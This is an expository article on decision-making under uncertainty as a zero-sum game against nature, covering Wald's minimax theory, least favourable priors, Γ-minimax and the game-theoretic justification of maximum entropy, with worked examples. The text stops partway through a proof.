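# Belief under uncertainty as a zero-sum game against nature

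## What does it mean to treat nature as an opponent?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. In its most common form, the Bayesian method, the chooser puts a probability on each possibility and takes the option with the best average result. A *game against nature* is a way of choosing, and also of forming beliefs, when the chooser has no good grounds for any particular probabilities. The chooser imagines a second player, Nature, who settles the unknown facts and gains whatever the chooser loses, which makes the game zero-sum. The chooser then takes the option whose worst result is least bad.

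The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistics on this idea between 1939 and 1950. Later writers extended it from choices to beliefs. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) showed in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* that finding the most uncertain distribution compatible with what one knows and finding the act with the smallest worst-case expected loss are two sides of one game. Infra-Bayesianism, a recent theory of how an agent can learn about a world too complicated for it to model exactly, also starts by imagining nature as an opponent.

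### Losses, priors and sets of priors

A stallholder has to load a cart before the day's weather is clear. The cart holds ice cream or umbrellas, one or the other. The day will be dry or wet. Decision theorists call the possible facts *states* and the options *acts*, and they attach a *loss* to each pairing. The stallholder's losses, counted in some unit of money from the best possible day, look like this:

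| | State 1: dry | State 2: rain |
|---|---|---|
| Act A: ice cream | 0 | 4 |
| Act B: umbrellas | 3 | 1 |

Economists usually work with utilities and statisticians with losses. A loss is a negative utility, so maximising the smallest utility ("maximin") is the same rule as minimising the largest loss ("minimax").

Suppose first that the stallholder gives rain a probability $p$. This assignment of probabilities to states is a *prior*. The *expected loss* of an act is its average loss, with each state weighted by its probability. It is $4p$ for ice cream and $3(1-p) + p = 3 - 2p$ for umbrellas. The act with the smallest expected loss is the *Bayes act* for that prior. The stallholder's Bayes act is ice cream when $p$ is below 1/2 and umbrellas when $p$ is above 1/2; at 1/2 both acts have an expected loss of 2. Tossing a coin between the acts never lowers the expected loss for a stallholder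 who has a prior, because an average of two numbers cannot be lower than the smaller one. Grünwald and Dawid prove this for decision problems in general.

Suppose the stallholder has no grounds for any single $p$. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight. It need not mean total ignorance, since every forecast the stallholder trusts might put the chance of rain between 20 and 40 per cent. The *credal set*, written Γ, contains all the probability distributions that the decision maker regards as possible. By convention it is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members). An act that minimises the greatest expected loss over Γ is a *robust Bayes act*, or Γ-minimax act.

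When the credal set Γ has only one member, the problem reduces to the ordinary Bayesian one. At the other extreme, Γ contains every distribution, and the decision maker knows only which states are possible. *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, a robotics text, considers just these two extremes, in which a robot either has no idea what nature will do or has observed nature and gathered statistics. Credal sets can also represent partial knowledge between the two.

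### The stallholder's game

Under total ignorance, choosing ice cream can lose 4 and choosing umbrellas can lose 3, so umbrellas offer the best guarantee of any single act, a loss of at most 3.

The stallholder can do better by rolling a die, loading ice cream on a 1 or a 2 and umbrellas otherwise. The expected loss is then $\frac{1}{3}\cdot 0 + \frac{2}{3}\cdot 3 = 2$ on a dry day and $\frac{1}{3}\cdot 4 + \frac{2}{3}\cdot 1 = 2$ on a wet day. A plan that leaves the act to chance with fixed odds is a *mixed strategy*, and a single act taken for certain is a *pure* one. The die guarantees an expected loss of 2, while the best pure strategy guarantees only that the loss won't exceed 3. Mixing helps here because wet weather causes losses mainly on ice cream and dry weather causes them only on umbrellas. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) gives a more general condition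 under which a random choice among several good solutions has a better worst case than any one of them, namely that no single input is bad for all of them.

These odds also make the stallholder's expected loss equal to 2 whatever the chance of rain. An act with the same expected loss under every distribution in the credal set is called an *equaliser*.

If Nature sets the chance of rain at $p$ and the stallholder responds with the Bayes act, the expected loss is the smaller of $4p$ and $3-2p$. This loss rises from 0 at $p = 0$ to a peak of 2 at $p = 1/2$, then falls to 1 at $p = 1$. As an opponent, Nature would therefore choose $p = 1/2$, the *least favourable prior*, which maximises the expected loss of the best response. Any other prior gives the stallholder a lower expected loss: at a 20 per cent chance of rain, ice cream loses only 0.8 on average, and at 90 per cent umbrellas lose 1.2.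 Kempthorne's lecture notes *Minimax Procedures* (2016) also describe a different kind of prior, one that is least favourable *to one given act*. For a stallholder who always carries ice cream, that prior is certain rain.

So Nature can ensure that the stallholder's expected loss is at least 2, and the stallholder can keep it to at most 2. The pair "rain with probability 1/2, ice cream with probability 1/3" is a *saddle point*, meaning that neither player gains by being the only one to change strategy.

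The least favourable prior does not by itself determine which act to choose. At $p = 1/2$, ice cream, umbrellas and every mixture of them are Bayes acts, but only the mixture with odds of one to two guarantees 2. Grünwald and Dawid make the same point with a simpler game, where a forecaster guesses a yes-or-no outcome and loses 1 for a wrong guess. Every way of guessing is a Bayes act against even odds, but only guessing by a fair coin flip is robust.

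### Why the order of moves can stop mattering

Either player can move first. If Nature does, the result is the *maximin* value (or lower value), which is the greatest loss Nature can force when the stallholder sees its choice before replying. If the stallholder moves first and Nature replies, the result is the *minimax* value (or upper value). With pure moves only, the two values differ in this game. Nature can force a loss of 1 when it moves first, by choosing rain, to which the stallholder replies with umbrellas. It can force a loss of 3 when the stallholder moves first.

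Maximin never exceeds minimax, in this game or any other, and Kempthorne gives the short proof. Write $r(\pi,\delta)$ for the expected loss under prior $\pi$ and act $\delta$. For any prior and any act $\delta'$, the best reply does at least as well as $\delta'$:

$$\min_\delta r(\pi,\delta) \le r(\pi,\delta').$$

Let Nature choose $\pi$ to make each side as large as possible. The inequality survives, and it holds for every $\delta'$, including the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. Hence

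$$\max_\pi \min_\delta r(\pi,\delta) \;\le\; \min_\delta \max_\pi r(\pi,\delta).$$

In plain words, replying is never worse than having to commit.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap closes once both sides may mix, provided each has finitely many pure moves. This is the *minimax theorem*. The common number is the *value* of the game, which is 2 for the stallholder. The tent shows why the theorem holds here. Two lines cross at its peak, one with slope 4 and the other with slope −2. Weights of 1/3 and 2/3 make the slopes cancel, since $\frac{1}{3}\cdot 4 - \frac{2}{3}\cdot 2 = 0$, so mixing the two acts in those proportions gives a flat line through the peak. This mixture is an equaliser, and the line's height is the amount Nature could force.

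Treating nature as an opponent also yields a test that statisticians often use. An equaliser is minimax if it is also a Bayes act for some prior in the credal set. Under that prior, no rival act has a lower expected loss, and a rival's worst-case expected loss is at least its expected loss under that prior. Since the equaliser's expected loss is the same under every prior in the set, no rival can have a lower worst case.

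The theorem extends well beyond finite tables, but it needs conditions. Grünwald and Dawid prove a version for a decision maker with a credal set Γ. If there are finitely many outcomes and losses are bounded, the game has a value whenever Γ is closed and convex. Without convexity, the order of play can matter. Suppose the stallholder trusts two forecasters, one of whom gives rain 20 per cent and the other 80, and Nature must pick one of them outright. If Nature moves first, it can force an expected loss of only 1.4, by picking 80 per cent, to which the stallholder's best response is umbrellas. If the stallholder moves first, he or she can guarantee no better than 2. If Nature can instead toss a fair coin between the forecasters, the chance of rain becomes 50 per cent and both orders of play give 2. A lottery over distributions has the same effect on expected losses as their average, so adding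 the averages to Γ makes no guarantee worse and removes the need to mention Nature's lotteries.

### Three different games

"A game against nature" can mean at least three things, and they do not always recommend the same act.

In the *outcome game* Nature picks the state itself. That is the stallholder's game above, and the answer was the die.

In the *credal-set game* Nature picks a distribution from Γ, and chance then draws the state. If the probability of rain is between 20 and 40 per cent, the worst expected loss is 1.6 for ice cream (at 40 per cent) and 2.6 for umbrellas (at 20 per cent). The robust Bayes act is ice cream every day, and using the die would only raise the worst expected loss. Nature's best choice is 40 per cent, the closest probability to even odds in Γ. Ice cream is not an equaliser at this saddle point, because its expected loss varies from 0.8 to 1.6 across Γ. If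 the forecasts had ranged from 40 to 70 per cent, Γ would have included even odds, and the robust Bayes act would again have been to use the die, with an expected loss of 2.

The outcome game is the special case of the credal-set game in which the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. An expected loss is a weighted average of losses, so no distribution can be worse than certainty of the worst outcome. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the engineering literature on credal sets (there called ambiguity sets), also notes that guarding against the worst distribution in this set is equivalent to guarding against the worst outcome.

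The *regret game* changes the score. *Regret* is the loss suffered minus the loss of the best act for the true state. Lecture slides from TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) give the recipe, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage: in each column of the table, compare every entry with the best one. On a dry day the best act loses 0 and on a wet day the best act loses 1, so the stallholder's table of regrets is

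| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 0 | 3 |
| Umbrellas | 3 | 0 |

A fair coin has an expected regret of 1.5 in either state, and no other strategy has a lower maximum expected regret. The die that minimised the maximum expected loss has an expected regret of 2 on dry days. But the coin's expected loss on wet days is 2.5, which is higher than the die's maximum expected loss.

The difference grows when some states are bad whatever one does. If the town charges every stall 10 on rainy days, rain becomes the worst state for either cart, and the minimax rule applied to losses selects umbrellas every day, even though the charge does not depend on what the cart holds. The regrets do not change. Regret can also be defined against a distribution, as an act's expected loss minus the Bayes act's expected loss under that distribution. Grünwald and Dawid call the game scored this way the derived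 game, consider it more natural for many statistical problems, and show that their minimax theorems broadly carry over to it.

### What Nature knows

The minimax theorem makes the order of commitment irrelevant only if Nature knows the stallholder's odds but not the roll of the die. Computer scientists call such a Nature an *oblivious adversary*. If Nature could see the roll before choosing the weather, it would send rain after ice cream, for a loss of 4, and sun after umbrellas, for a loss of 3. A stallholder who loads ice cream with probability $q$ would then lose $3 + q$ on average. The best choice is $q = 0$, which returns the guarantee to 3, so rolling the die no longer helps.

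Whether randomising protects anyone therefore depends on timing, which the loss table does not show. In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, Ke and Zhang (2020) model the preferences of a decision maker who believes that nature has already chosen a set of priors before she moves and will choose one prior from that set afterwards. Randomising can then remove some of the effect of her uncertainty, but not all of it. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, describe someone who avoids randomising beforehand because, for her, it adds to the number of uncertain events that matter and hedges against none of them. By contrast, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, in *“Dice”-sion–Making Under Uncertainty*, prove that for any risk measure averse to this kind of uncertainty, there is some decision problem in which a randomised decision strictly beats every deterministic one.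 Their device, like the stallholder's die, is independent of all the uncertain factors. The disagreement seems to be more about whether the unknown distribution is already fixed when the die lands than about mathematics.

The same question arises in experiments. Experimenters often pay a subject for only one of several decisions, drawn at random, and *Randomize at your own Risk* points out that this draw already gives the subject a randomising device that might reduce uncertainty.

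Timing matters again when the decision maker can observe something before acting, as when the stallholder checks the morning sky before loading. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) treat Nature as a bookie and distinguish two games. In the first, the bookie chooses a joint distribution for sky and rain before the sky is visible. In the second, the bookie chooses after seeing the sky. The minimax act can differ between the games even though the credal set and the losses are the same, because the bookie can use the observation only in the second.

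### A device for computing guarantees

Treating nature as an opponent does not require believing that the universe is hostile. In Grünwald and Dawid's basic game, Nature takes no account of the decision maker's act. In most practical situations, Grünwald and Halpern write, agents are "not really confronted with a bookie who tries to make them suffer"; they know only that the distribution lies in some set, and they prepare for the worst member of it. *On Decision Theory Under Competition* replaces nature with a self-seeking rational opponent, so assumptions about that opponent can be factually right or wrong. The stallholder does not face this question, because Nature by definition gains whatever the stallholder loses.

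The guarantee of 2 therefore holds whether or not the weather is hostile, so long as it does not respond to the die. But if the chance of rain is in fact 10 per cent, the die still loses 2 on average, while ice cream would lose only 0.4. Nor does the calculation give the stallholder a reason to think that rain *has* a probability of 1/2. The even odds came from the loss table, and changing the loss from wet ice cream would change Nature's favourite prior without changing the weather. The case for reasoning this way depends on the separate question of whether the opponent is ever more than a device, so that its favourite prior describes the world or at least deserves belief.

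## What did Wald prove, and is his worst-case prior a belief?

The stallholder chooses once, with no evidence, but statisticians usually see data before they act. Abraham Wald's theory is about choosing, before the data arrive, a policy for using them. Until the late 1930s statisticians mostly treated testing a hypothesis and estimating a quantity as separate subjects. A paper Wald published in 1939 treated both as cases of one problem, in which someone must act, the loss depends on an unknown state, and the data give partial information about that state. The paper already contained priors, minimax rules and the least favourable prior. Jacob Wolfowitz, Wald's student and later his collaborator, called it "probably Wald's most important single paper", according to *Abraham Wald*, a biography in MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics.

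Scholars have disagreed about how much the 1939 paper owed to von Neumann's 1928 theorem, according to another MacTutor biography. Wald made the connection with games explicit in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945). His book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), published the year he died, contains the fullest version of the theory.

### Rules and their risks

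A *decision rule* assigns an act, or a probability distribution over acts, to every possible set of data. In Wald's book, a rule also specifies which observations to make and when to stop, and the loss includes the cost of observing. A state is now a probability distribution for the data, and the statistician knows only that the true one belongs to a given class. The *risk function* of a rule gives its expected loss in each state, averaged over the data that state could produce.

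Wald compares two rules for deciding whether an unknown mean is below zero, based on nine measurements with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. One uses the sign of the measurements' average, and the other uses the sign of their median. If the true mean is 0.5, by Wald's formulas, the average rule has a 6.7 per cent chance of error and the median rule has an 11 per cent chance. The average rule has lower risk at every true mean far enough from zero for a wrong decision to incur a loss, and the two rules have equal risk elsewhere. The median rule is therefore *inadmissible*, meaning that some other rule has a risk at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no such alternative exists.

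Admissibility is a weak requirement. Under squared-error loss, for example, a rule that estimates a coin's chance of heads as 0.37 whatever the tosses show is admissible, because any rule that sometimes gives a different estimate does worse when the chance really is 0.37.

### The complete class theorem

Most pairs of sensible rules have risk functions that cross, so neither rule is better everywhere. Wald looked for a smaller set of rules to choose from. He used the idea of a *complete class*, which he credits to the statistician Erich Lehmann. For every rule outside a complete class, some rule inside it is uniformly better, so a statistician can ignore the rules outside it without accepting higher risk.

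Wald proved that the Bayes rules form a complete class. A Bayes rule, the counterpart of a Bayes act, has the smallest average risk when some prior weights the states. The version of the theorem with weaker assumptions requires, among other things, a bounded loss, a cost of observing that grows without limit as observations accumulate, and a set of available rules that contains mixtures of its members. Under these assumptions, the complete class consists of rules that are Bayes "in the wide sense". For such a rule, there is a sequence of priors along which the gap between its average risk and the lowest attainable average risk shrinks to zero. If the class of states is also compact, and the loss varies continuously with the state, then rules that are Bayes against a single prior suffice. (Compactness means, roughly, that no sequence of states can go to infinity or approach a limit outside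 the class.) Both versions cover only rules whose risk is bounded.

The proof uses Nature in an unexpected way. Take any rule $\delta_0$ that is not Bayes in the wide sense. In every state $F$, subtract its risk $r(F,\delta_0)$ from all the losses. This makes a new game in which $\delta_0$ scores exactly zero whatever Nature does. Let $\delta_1$ be a minimax rule for the new game. Since $\delta_0$ already guarantees zero, $\delta_1$ must guarantee zero or less, which means

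$$r(F,\delta_1) - r(F,\delta_0) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } F.$$

So $\delta_1$ is nowhere worse than $\delta_0$. Because $\delta_1$ is minimax, it is also Bayes in the wide sense, by a result described below. It remains Bayes in this sense in the original game, because subtracting the same amount from every rule's loss in a given state doesn't change how the rules compare under any prior. Since $\delta_0$ is not Bayes in the wide sense, the two rules must differ in risk in some state, and $\delta_1$ is strictly better there.

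Imagining an opponent is thus a way to prove a theorem that is useful even to people who have no interest in worst cases. Wald gave this as one of his two reasons for studying minimax rules. The other was that a minimax rule seems reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a rule can be Bayes, at least in the wide sense, without being admissible. Wald wrote that nobody had yet thoroughly investigated when Bayes rules are admissible, though he noted that they are when all the Bayes rules for a prior have the same risk function. Charles Stein later found a famous counterexample in the problem of estimating three or more unrelated normal means with squared error. The obvious method, reporting the observed averages, is minimax and Bayes in the wide sense, but a rule that shrinks the averages towards a common point has a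 lower total risk whatever the true means are.

### When a minimax rule has a prior behind it

Von Neumann's theorem covers finitely many pure moves, while a statistician typically faces infinitely many states and rules. Wald uses a small game to show that the theorem can fail in the infinite case. Each player names a positive whole number, and the larger number wins 1 from the smaller. A player who must commit to a strategy first, even a randomised one, loses almost always, because the opponent can name a number large enough to beat nearly every number that strategy might produce. The lower value is therefore −1, the upper value is 1, and there is no saddle point.

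Wald's assumptions exclude such cases. Under the weaker set, the statistical game has a value, a minimax rule exists, and every minimax rule is Bayes in the wide sense. If compactness and continuity also hold, Nature has an optimal strategy, called a least favourable prior, and every minimax rule is Bayes against it. A minimax rule's risk then equals its maximum at every state in the prior's support, meaning every state whose neighbourhoods all have positive prior probability.

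The extra conditions matter in ordinary problems. Wald's 1949 paper *Statistical Decision Functions* observed that the class of all normal distributions with variance 1 is not compact, because the mean can be any number. Limiting the mean to a closed and bounded range usually restores compactness, and he thought practical problems often allow this. Without a limit, the average of the measurements is still a minimax estimate of the mean under squared error, but there is no least favourable, or worst-case, prior to interpret as a belief. Such a prior would have to spread probability evenly over an infinite line, which no probability distribution can do. A sequence of ever wider priors can only approach it.

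Wald's book matches games to statistics item by item, with Nature as player 1 and the experimenter as player 2, but says the correspondence is incomplete because "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk. He called it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did, since the experimenter does not know Nature's choice. He also thought that in many problems one cannot assume a prior distribution exists, and that where one does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it. He included Bayes rules mainly because his theorems needed them.

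### A hundred items from a large lot

Wald repeatedly uses the inspection of manufactured goods as an example. Suppose an inspector tests $n = 100$ items from a very large lot, finds $X$ defective, and must estimate the proportion $p$ of the lot that is defective. Her loss is the squared error of the estimate.

Consider estimates of the form $(X+a)/(n+2a)$, which amount to adding $a$ imaginary defective items and $a$ imaginary sound ones to the sample. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. Here the variance is $np(1-p)/(n+2a)^2$ and the bias is $a(1-2p)/(n+2a)$. Since $(1-2p)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$, the risk is

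$$R(p) = \frac{np(1-p) + a^2(1-2p)^2}{(n+2a)^2} = \frac{a^2 + (n-4a^2)\,p(1-p)}{(n+2a)^2}.$$

The unknown $p$ drops out of the risk when $4a^2 = n$, or $a = \sqrt{n}/2$. For 100 items, $a$ is 5, the estimate is $(X+5)/110$, and the risk is $25/110^2 = 1/484$, or about 0.00207, for every $p$.

This equaliser is minimax if it is also the Bayes rule for some prior. A suitable prior comes from the *beta distributions* over proportions between 0 and 1. Beta($a$, $a$) is symmetric about one half and more concentrated there the larger $a$ is. Under squared error, the Bayes estimate is the mean of the prior updated on the data, which for Beta($a$, $a$) is $(X+a)/(n+2a)$. Setting $a = 5$ gives the equaliser, so it is Bayes against Beta(5, 5). It is therefore minimax, and Beta(5, 5) is least favourable.

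The obvious alternative is the plain proportion $X/100$, which is unbiased. Its risk is $p(1-p)/100$, which peaks at 0.0025 when half the lot is defective. The minimax estimate lowers that peak by 17 per cent, but the plain proportion does better whenever $p$ is more than about 0.21 away from one half. If 1 per cent of the lot is defective, the plain proportion has a risk of about 0.0001, roughly a twentieth of the minimax risk. An inspector who finds a single defective item and follows the minimax rule reports that 5.5 per cent of the lot is bad. For a factory whose defect rates usually run at 1 or 2 per cent, that estimate is needlessly pessimistic, because the rule guards against a lot that is half defective.

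Larger samples make the bargain worse:

| Items tested | Least favourable prior | Its probability that $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 | Minimax risk | Highest risk of $X/n$ | Where minimax does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Beta(1, 1), uniform | 20% | 0.0278 | 0.0625 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
| 100 | Beta(5, 5) | 47% | 0.00207 | 0.00250 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 10,000 | Beta(50, 50) | 96% | 0.0000245 | 0.0000250 | 0.43 to 0.57 |

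With a sample of four items, the minimax estimate more than halves the worst-case risk and has lower risk over most of the range of possible defect rates. With ten thousand items, it reduces the worst-case risk by 2 per cent and has lower risk only when the lot is very close to half defective.

### Could anyone hold this prior as an opinion?

The third column of the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that the least favourable prior expresses an opinion about the lot. One inspector might plan to test four items from a lot, and another ten thousand items from the same lot. If their priors were opinions, then before any testing the first would think it 20 per cent likely that between 40 and 60 per cent of the items are defective, and the second would think it 96 per cent likely. They could bet against each other at those odds, although they differ only in their plans.

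Treating the prior as a belief also leads to odd estimates. Suppose the second inspector has to stop after 100 items, having found one defective. If Beta(50, 50) were really her belief, she would have to estimate the defect rate at 51/200, or 25.5 per cent. A colleague who had planned only 100 tests would estimate 5.5 per cent from the same items.

The formula $\sqrt{n}/2$ is the same for lots, coins and elections, and for samples whose size somebody else picked. It therefore doesn't express the inspector's opinion about $p$, although she might have chosen a large sample because she already suspected a rate near one half, where estimates are noisiest. The formula comes from Nature's position in the game. Nature favors values near one half because data are least informative there, but if it always chose exactly one half, the inspector could answer "one half" without looking at the data and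 lose nothing. Nature therefore has to vary $p$ just enough to keep the data worth consulting, and the more data the inspector has, the less variation that takes.

The prior also depends on the losses, as the stallholder's even odds did. Dividing the squared error by $p(1-p)$ makes a given error count for more when the true rate is extreme, and the plain proportion $X/n$ then has a constant risk of $1/n$. Since $X/n$ is also the Bayes estimate for the uniform prior under this loss, it is minimax and the uniform prior is least favourable, for every sample size. The prior no longer depends on the plan, but with 100 items the change of loss has moved the inspector's supposed opinion from Beta(5, 5) to uniform.

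The game also doesn't always single out one prior. With four items and ordinary squared error, the Bayes estimate depends only on the prior's first five moments (the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^5$). The uniform prior shares those moments with a prior that allows just three defect rates, about 0.11, 0.50 and 0.89, with probabilities 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18. Both priors are least favourable and yield the estimate $(X+1)/6$. As opinions they are very different, because someone who holds the uniform prior considers every rate equally likely, while someone who holds the other rules out all but three.

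The best defence of the minimax inspector is that she never claimed to believe the prior. She uses it to prove that no rule has a better guarantee than hers. Her equaliser is Bayes against Beta(5, 5), so no rule can keep its risk below 1/484 at every value of $p$. After the proof she no longer needs the prior, and it isn't a problem if several priors would have worked.

No single prior explains her estimates for both four items and ten thousand, so the claim that she believes Beta(5, 5) fails across problems. It has some force within a single problem, where her estimates are identical to those of someone who does believe it, if a belief is whatever guides a person's choices. The complete class theorem weakens the claim further. A proportion must lie between 0 and 1, so the compactness condition holds, and every admissible estimate is Bayes against some prior. For the plain proportion, $X/100$,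 one such prior puts all its probability on the lot being either entirely defective or entirely sound. Under that prior a mixed sample has probability zero, so any estimate is permissible after one, including $X/100$. Nobody who reports $X/100$ believes the lot must be all defective or all sound, so finding a prior that matches a rule is very weak evidence of what the person using the rule thinks.

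So the certificate reading seems right for this example. But if the prior is only a step in a proof, then $(X+5)/110$ has no support beyond the guarantee, and an inspector with good reason to expect few defects should not want that guarantee. Leonard Savage raised a different objection, that guarding against the worst loss can make evidence worthless. The rule does use this inspector's evidence, but it ignores what she knew beforehand.

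### From every prior to some priors

Wald's inspector could rule out some states, such as defect rates above 10 per cent, but she could not specify that high rates were possible yet uncommon, because Nature could choose any prior over the remaining states. Herbert Robbins in 1951 and I. J. Good in 1952 proposed Γ-minimax, which addresses this by letting Nature choose only from a restricted set of priors.

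Suppose the factory's records show that defect rates average 5 per cent over many lots, but do not show how the rates vary from lot to lot. Let Γ contain every prior for $p$ with a mean $m$ of 0.05, and consider the estimate $(X+10m)/110$. The same sum of variance and squared bias as before gives it the risk

$$R(p) = \frac{(1-2m)\,p + m^2}{121}.$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so its average over lots depends only on the average of $p$, which is $m$ for every prior in Γ. The average risk is therefore $m(1-m)/121$ throughout Γ, so the rule is an equaliser. It is also the Bayes rule for Beta(0.5, 9.5), which belongs to Γ, so it is Γ-minimax. With $m = 0.05$ the estimate is $(X+0.5)/110$ and its guaranteed average risk is about 0.00039, less than a fifth of the 0.00207 that Wald's rule guarantees. An inspector who finds one defective item reports 1.4 per cent. Setting $m$ to one half gives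 Wald's estimate, $(X+5)/110$, so his rule would be the right one for her if she knew that the mean defect rate was 50 per cent.

The new guarantee is narrower because it holds only on average over lots, and only if the 5 per cent figure is right. In a lot that is half defective, the estimate has a risk of 0.0037, nearly twice that of Wald's rule. The least favourable prior is still not a belief, because it changes with the sample size, becoming Beta(5, 95) for ten thousand items. Γ now represents the inspector's belief, which she can check against the factory's records. How large to make that set is a separate problem.

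## Why is the maximum-entropy distribution the safest forecast?

Wald's inspector had to report a number, and her least favourable prior was a separate object that helped justify it. When the act is itself a probability forecast, the act and the prior can be the same distribution. Suppose a forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If her credal set Γ is closed and convex, the forecast that minimizes her worst-case expected loss is the member of Γ with the highest entropy, and Nature's best choice against her is that same distribution. Many people who use this distribution arrived at it without thinking of an opponent.

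### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced entropy in 1948 as a measure of the uncertainty in a probability distribution. If the distribution $P$ gives outcome $x$ the probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(P) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

The term $-\log p(x)$ is large for improbable outcomes, so entropy is the average surprise of someone who knows the distribution. Entropy is measured in *bits* with base-2 logarithms and in *nats* with natural logarithms, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. An outcome that is certain has zero entropy, a fair coin has 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has 0.469 bits. A fair die has $\ln 6$, or 1.792 nats, which is more than any other distribution over six faces.

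The physicist Edwin Jaynes made entropy into a rule for choosing probabilities, a subject he covered in two 1957 papers and in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962 (Penfield, 2003). When someone knows only that the true distribution belongs to some set but needs a single distribution to work with, his *maximum-entropy principle* selects the member with the highest entropy. The usual intuition is that any other member would express more certainty than the information supports. This has some appeal, but it doesn't explain what someone could lose by picking a different member. Grünwald and Dawid consider the published rationales for the principle often unclear or disputed. They offer the game against Nature as an alternative rationale, without taking a side on whether anyone should maximise entropy.

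According to van Enk's *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (2014), Jaynes invented a problem about a die as a simple illustration of the procedure. As Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* words it, we learn only that the average number of spots in $N$ tosses was 4.5, not the 3.5 we would expect from an honest die. We then have to give a probability to each face on the next toss. The standard treatment takes 4.5 as the exact expected value for that toss, so Γ contains every distribution over the six faces with a mean of 4.5. These distributions differ widely. One gives 4 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each, another does the same for 3 and 6, and a third gives 1 a probability of 0.3 and 6 a probability of 0.7.

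### The log-loss game

In the log-loss game, the forecaster announces a distribution $q$, the outcome $x$ occurs, and she loses $-\log q(x)$. She loses 1 bit if she gave the outcome a probability of one half, 3.3 bits if she gave it one tenth, and an infinite amount if she gave it zero.

A forecaster who knows that outcomes follow $P$ can do no better than to announce $P$. This fact is called the *information inequality*:

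$$E_P[-\log q(X)] \;\ge\; E_P[-\log p(X)] = H(P),$$

where $E_P$ is the average under $P$. It follows from the fact that $\ln t$ is never greater than $t-1$. Putting $q(x)/p(x)$ in place of $t$ and averaging under $P$, the right-hand side comes to at most $1 - 1 = 0$, so $q$ cannot have a lower expected loss than $p$. Since $\ln t$ equals $t-1$ only at $t=1$, any forecast other than $P$ does strictly worse.

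Entropy is therefore the expected loss that remains when the forecaster knows the distribution. Read this way, Jaynes's principle solves the game in which Nature moves first. Nature picks a distribution from Γ, the forecaster sees it and uses it as her forecast, and her expected loss is its entropy. A forecaster who doesn't know the distribution has to move first, so she needs the forecast whose worst expected loss over Γ is smallest. The argument so far doesn't show that the two problems have the same answer.

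A forecast's log loss measures quantities that matter in practice, such as the length of messages. Suppose a sender encodes outcomes as strings of binary digits, and no string is the beginning of another, so that the receiver can tell where each one ends. A string of $k$ digits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-k}$, so a code with strings of 1, 2, 3 and 3 digits for four outcomes corresponds to the forecast 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8. The log loss in bits is then the length of the string for the outcome that occurs. Strings have whole numbers of digits, so for most forecasts the match is only approximate.

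Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, linked maximum entropy to a game. An observer chooses a code, Nature chooses a distribution consistent with what the observer knows, and the observer's loss is the average code length. Topsøe considered the game-theoretic point of view the main novelty of his paper. Grünwald and Dawid trace the result back at least to him and wrote that it had attracted little attention. Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) call this the Code Length Game and consider it more basic than Jaynes's principle, because searching for the observer's best code leads directly to the maximum-entropy distribution.

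Log loss also measures how fast a gambler's money grows. Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, describes a lottery in which every ticket costs 1 unit and every winning ticket pays the same amount. Suppose the lottery is on a die and a winning ticket pays 6. If a gambler divides all her capital among the faces in proportions $q$, it is multiplied by $6q(x)$ when face $x$ comes up. The logarithm of that factor is $\ln 6$ minus her log loss in nats. If she plays once and cares only about her average winnings, she should bet everything on the likeliest face. If she reinvests her winnings each round, that plan ruins her the first time another face comes up. Grünwald shows that over many independent rounds, a gambler whose strategy has a higher expected logarithm ends up exponentially richer with probability 1. Maximising this growth rate is called *Kelly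 gambling*. A Kelly gambler who knows only that the die belongs to Γ, and who wants the best guaranteed growth rate, should bet according to the forecast with the smallest worst-case log loss.

### The proof

The two orders of play do give the same answer for sets like the one in Jaynes's problem. Grünwald and Dawid give a short proof for any Γ defined by a known mean. Let $t(x)$ be the quantity whose mean is known, such as the number of spots, and let $\tau$ be that mean. Γ contains every distribution $P$ with $E_P[t(X)] = \tau$.

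The proof starts from a distribution $P^*$ of *exponential form*,

$$p^*(x) = e^{\alpha_0 + \alpha t(x)},$$

where $\alpha_0$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\alpha$ makes the mean equal $\tau$. For the die, this form means that each face is $r = e^\alpha$ times as probable as the face with one spot fewer. When $r$ is close to zero nearly every toss is a 1, and when $r$ is very large nearly every toss is a 6. The mean rises continuously in between, so some value of $r$ gives a mean of 4.5. It is about 1.449.

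The forecast $p^*$ is an equaliser. Taking the logarithm turns the exponential into a straight line in $t(x)$, so under any $P$ in Γ its expected loss is

$$E_P[-\log p^*(X)] = -\alpha_0 - \alpha E_P[t(X)] = -\alpha_0 - \alpha\tau.$$

The expected loss from forecasting $P^*$ depends only on the mean of $t$, which is the same for every distribution in Γ. Since $P^*$ itself belongs to Γ, this loss equals $H(P^*)$ under all of them. Topsøe noticed that the reasoning also works in reverse. If a code is to have the same average length under every consistent distribution, its lengths must be linear in $t$, which leads to the exponential form.

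It follows that $P^*$ has the highest entropy in Γ. For any $P$ in Γ,

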